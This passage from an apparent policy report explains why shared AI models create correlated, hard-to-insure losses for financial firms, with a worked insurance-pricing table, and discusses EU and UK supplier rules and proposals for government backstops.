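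The duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duty took effect. The postponement that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 applies to the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, not to this duty.

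This duty and the financial rules cover different failures. A developer could guard its model's weights very well and still have a three-hour outage that stops a bank's customer service. Shelby makes the same point about the whole Act, which he sees as mainly concerned with whether an AI system is safe and fair, while the financial rules concern whether a bank's service can continue without that system. The Act does not define "adequate", so the duty's effect depends largely on what the Commission accepts.

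### Why simultaneous losses are hard to insure

An insurer collects premiums from many customers and pays the few who have a loss. It can bear one very large loss because the policy caps the payout and other customers' premiums help to cover it. This arrangement stops working if most customers claim at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could not readily price an AI provider's mistake that caused "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

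An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs $1 million, expects to pay $10 million a year. British and EU rules generally require an insurer to hold enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200. If the failures are independent, $19 million is enough. If all 1,000 customers depend on one model that has a 1% chance per year of failing for everyone, the expected payout is still $10 million, but the insurer needs $1 billion.

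Investors who provide this money want a return on it. If they want 10% a year on everything above the average claims, the insurer has to charge:

price per customer = (average claims + 10% × (money needed − average claims)) ÷ 1,000

| Situation | Average claims a year | Money needed | Price per customer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent failures | $10 million | $19 million | $10,900 |
| One model shared by all | $10 million | $1,000 million | $109,000 |
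| Four models with independent flaws, 250 customers each | $10 million | $250 million | $34,000 |
| One shared model, repaired before four-fifths of customers are harmed | $2 million | $200 million | $21,800 |
| Four models and fast repair | $2 million | $50 million | $6,800 |

A shared model makes the insurance ten times as expensive, although the average loss per customer is no higher. Few businesses would pay $109,000 to insure against an average loss of $10,000. Using several models and repairing flaws quickly both help, but only fast repair reduces the average loss.

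The benefit of using several models disappears if a flaw that affects all four is likely to appear more often than once in 200 years, because the insurer then needs the full $1 billion again. This is a realistic worry because some attacks transfer between companies' models. An insurer therefore has reason to ask which models its customers use, which clouds those models run on, and how quickly somebody can repair them.

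Reuters reported that Denis Beau of the Bank of France has suggested regulators might eventually set deadlines for installing security patches. But the Bank of England warned in July that more frequent patching can itself disrupt services if firms manage it badly, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024.

### Exclusions and government backstops

Many existing policies do not mention AI, so it is unclear whether they cover losses that AI causes. Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks until the insurance market Lloyd's of London required clearer wording. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats, including AI worms, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that some insurers now cover particular failures, such as a model's invented answers or declining accuracy, while others exclude generative AI from general liability policies. They judged dependence on a few leading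 models to be the clearest new problem for insurers, because one failure could cause claims against many insurers at once. The comparison relies on public descriptions of policies, whose actual terms may be narrower.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at AI model providers for now, because they consider these losses uninsurable. They also recommend that insurers track how much of their business depends on each provider and work with risk modelling specialists to calculate an extra charge for shared failures. The lead author works for a company that specialises in AI insurance, but this advice would reduce what such companies can sell.

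The exclusion protects insurers but leaves businesses uninsured against a provider's failure, which they can do little to prevent. For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues propose a fund owned by AI developers, bonds whose investors lose money after a catastrophe, and government backstops that pay for losses above a certain level. They warn that $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew cover in a panic, much as the loss of terrorism insurance halted construction projects after the 11 September 2001 attacks. A backstop would weaken the incentive to avoid shared suppliers, unless the government charged more to those who depend on them most.

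### Objections to supplier rules

Supplier rules may help the largest companies. A legal and testing team that costs $5 million a year is a trivial expense for Microsoft but could ruin a start-up, and banks may treat designation as an endorsement. Suppliers can volunteer for the EU regime, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. AI companies have shown interest in joining, which is consistent with the concern that the rules favor large companies. But designation puts the heaviest duties on suppliers that are already large or hard to replace. DORA's contract terms are a greater danger to small suppliers because they apply to anyone who sells technology services to an EU financial firm. The regimes are too new for evidence of their effect on market shares.

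Supervisors may also lack the staff and technical access to find serious faults. PayTechLaw reported that the EU authorities planned to start with about 30 supervisors, fewer than two for each designated company, although national regulators add staff to the inspection teams. British and EU regulators agreed in January 2026 to share incident reports and coordinate inspections, which should save some work on suppliers that both have designated. Supervisors who check only for outages would miss what Shelby calls silent degradation, in which an AI model answers every request on time but its answers get worse. The Bank of England works with the government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models, but this does not give the Bank a right to inspect a developer that nobody has designated.

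Finally, a bank might satisfy its supervisor by using two suppliers, even if both depend on the same cloud or are vulnerable to the same attacks. Rehearsing a cloud disruption can reveal a shared cloud better than a list of contracts can. British financial firms and authorities rehearsed their response to a worldwide cloud disruption on 8 October 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). To find weaknesses that the two suppliers' models share, a bank would also have to try the same attacks on both models.
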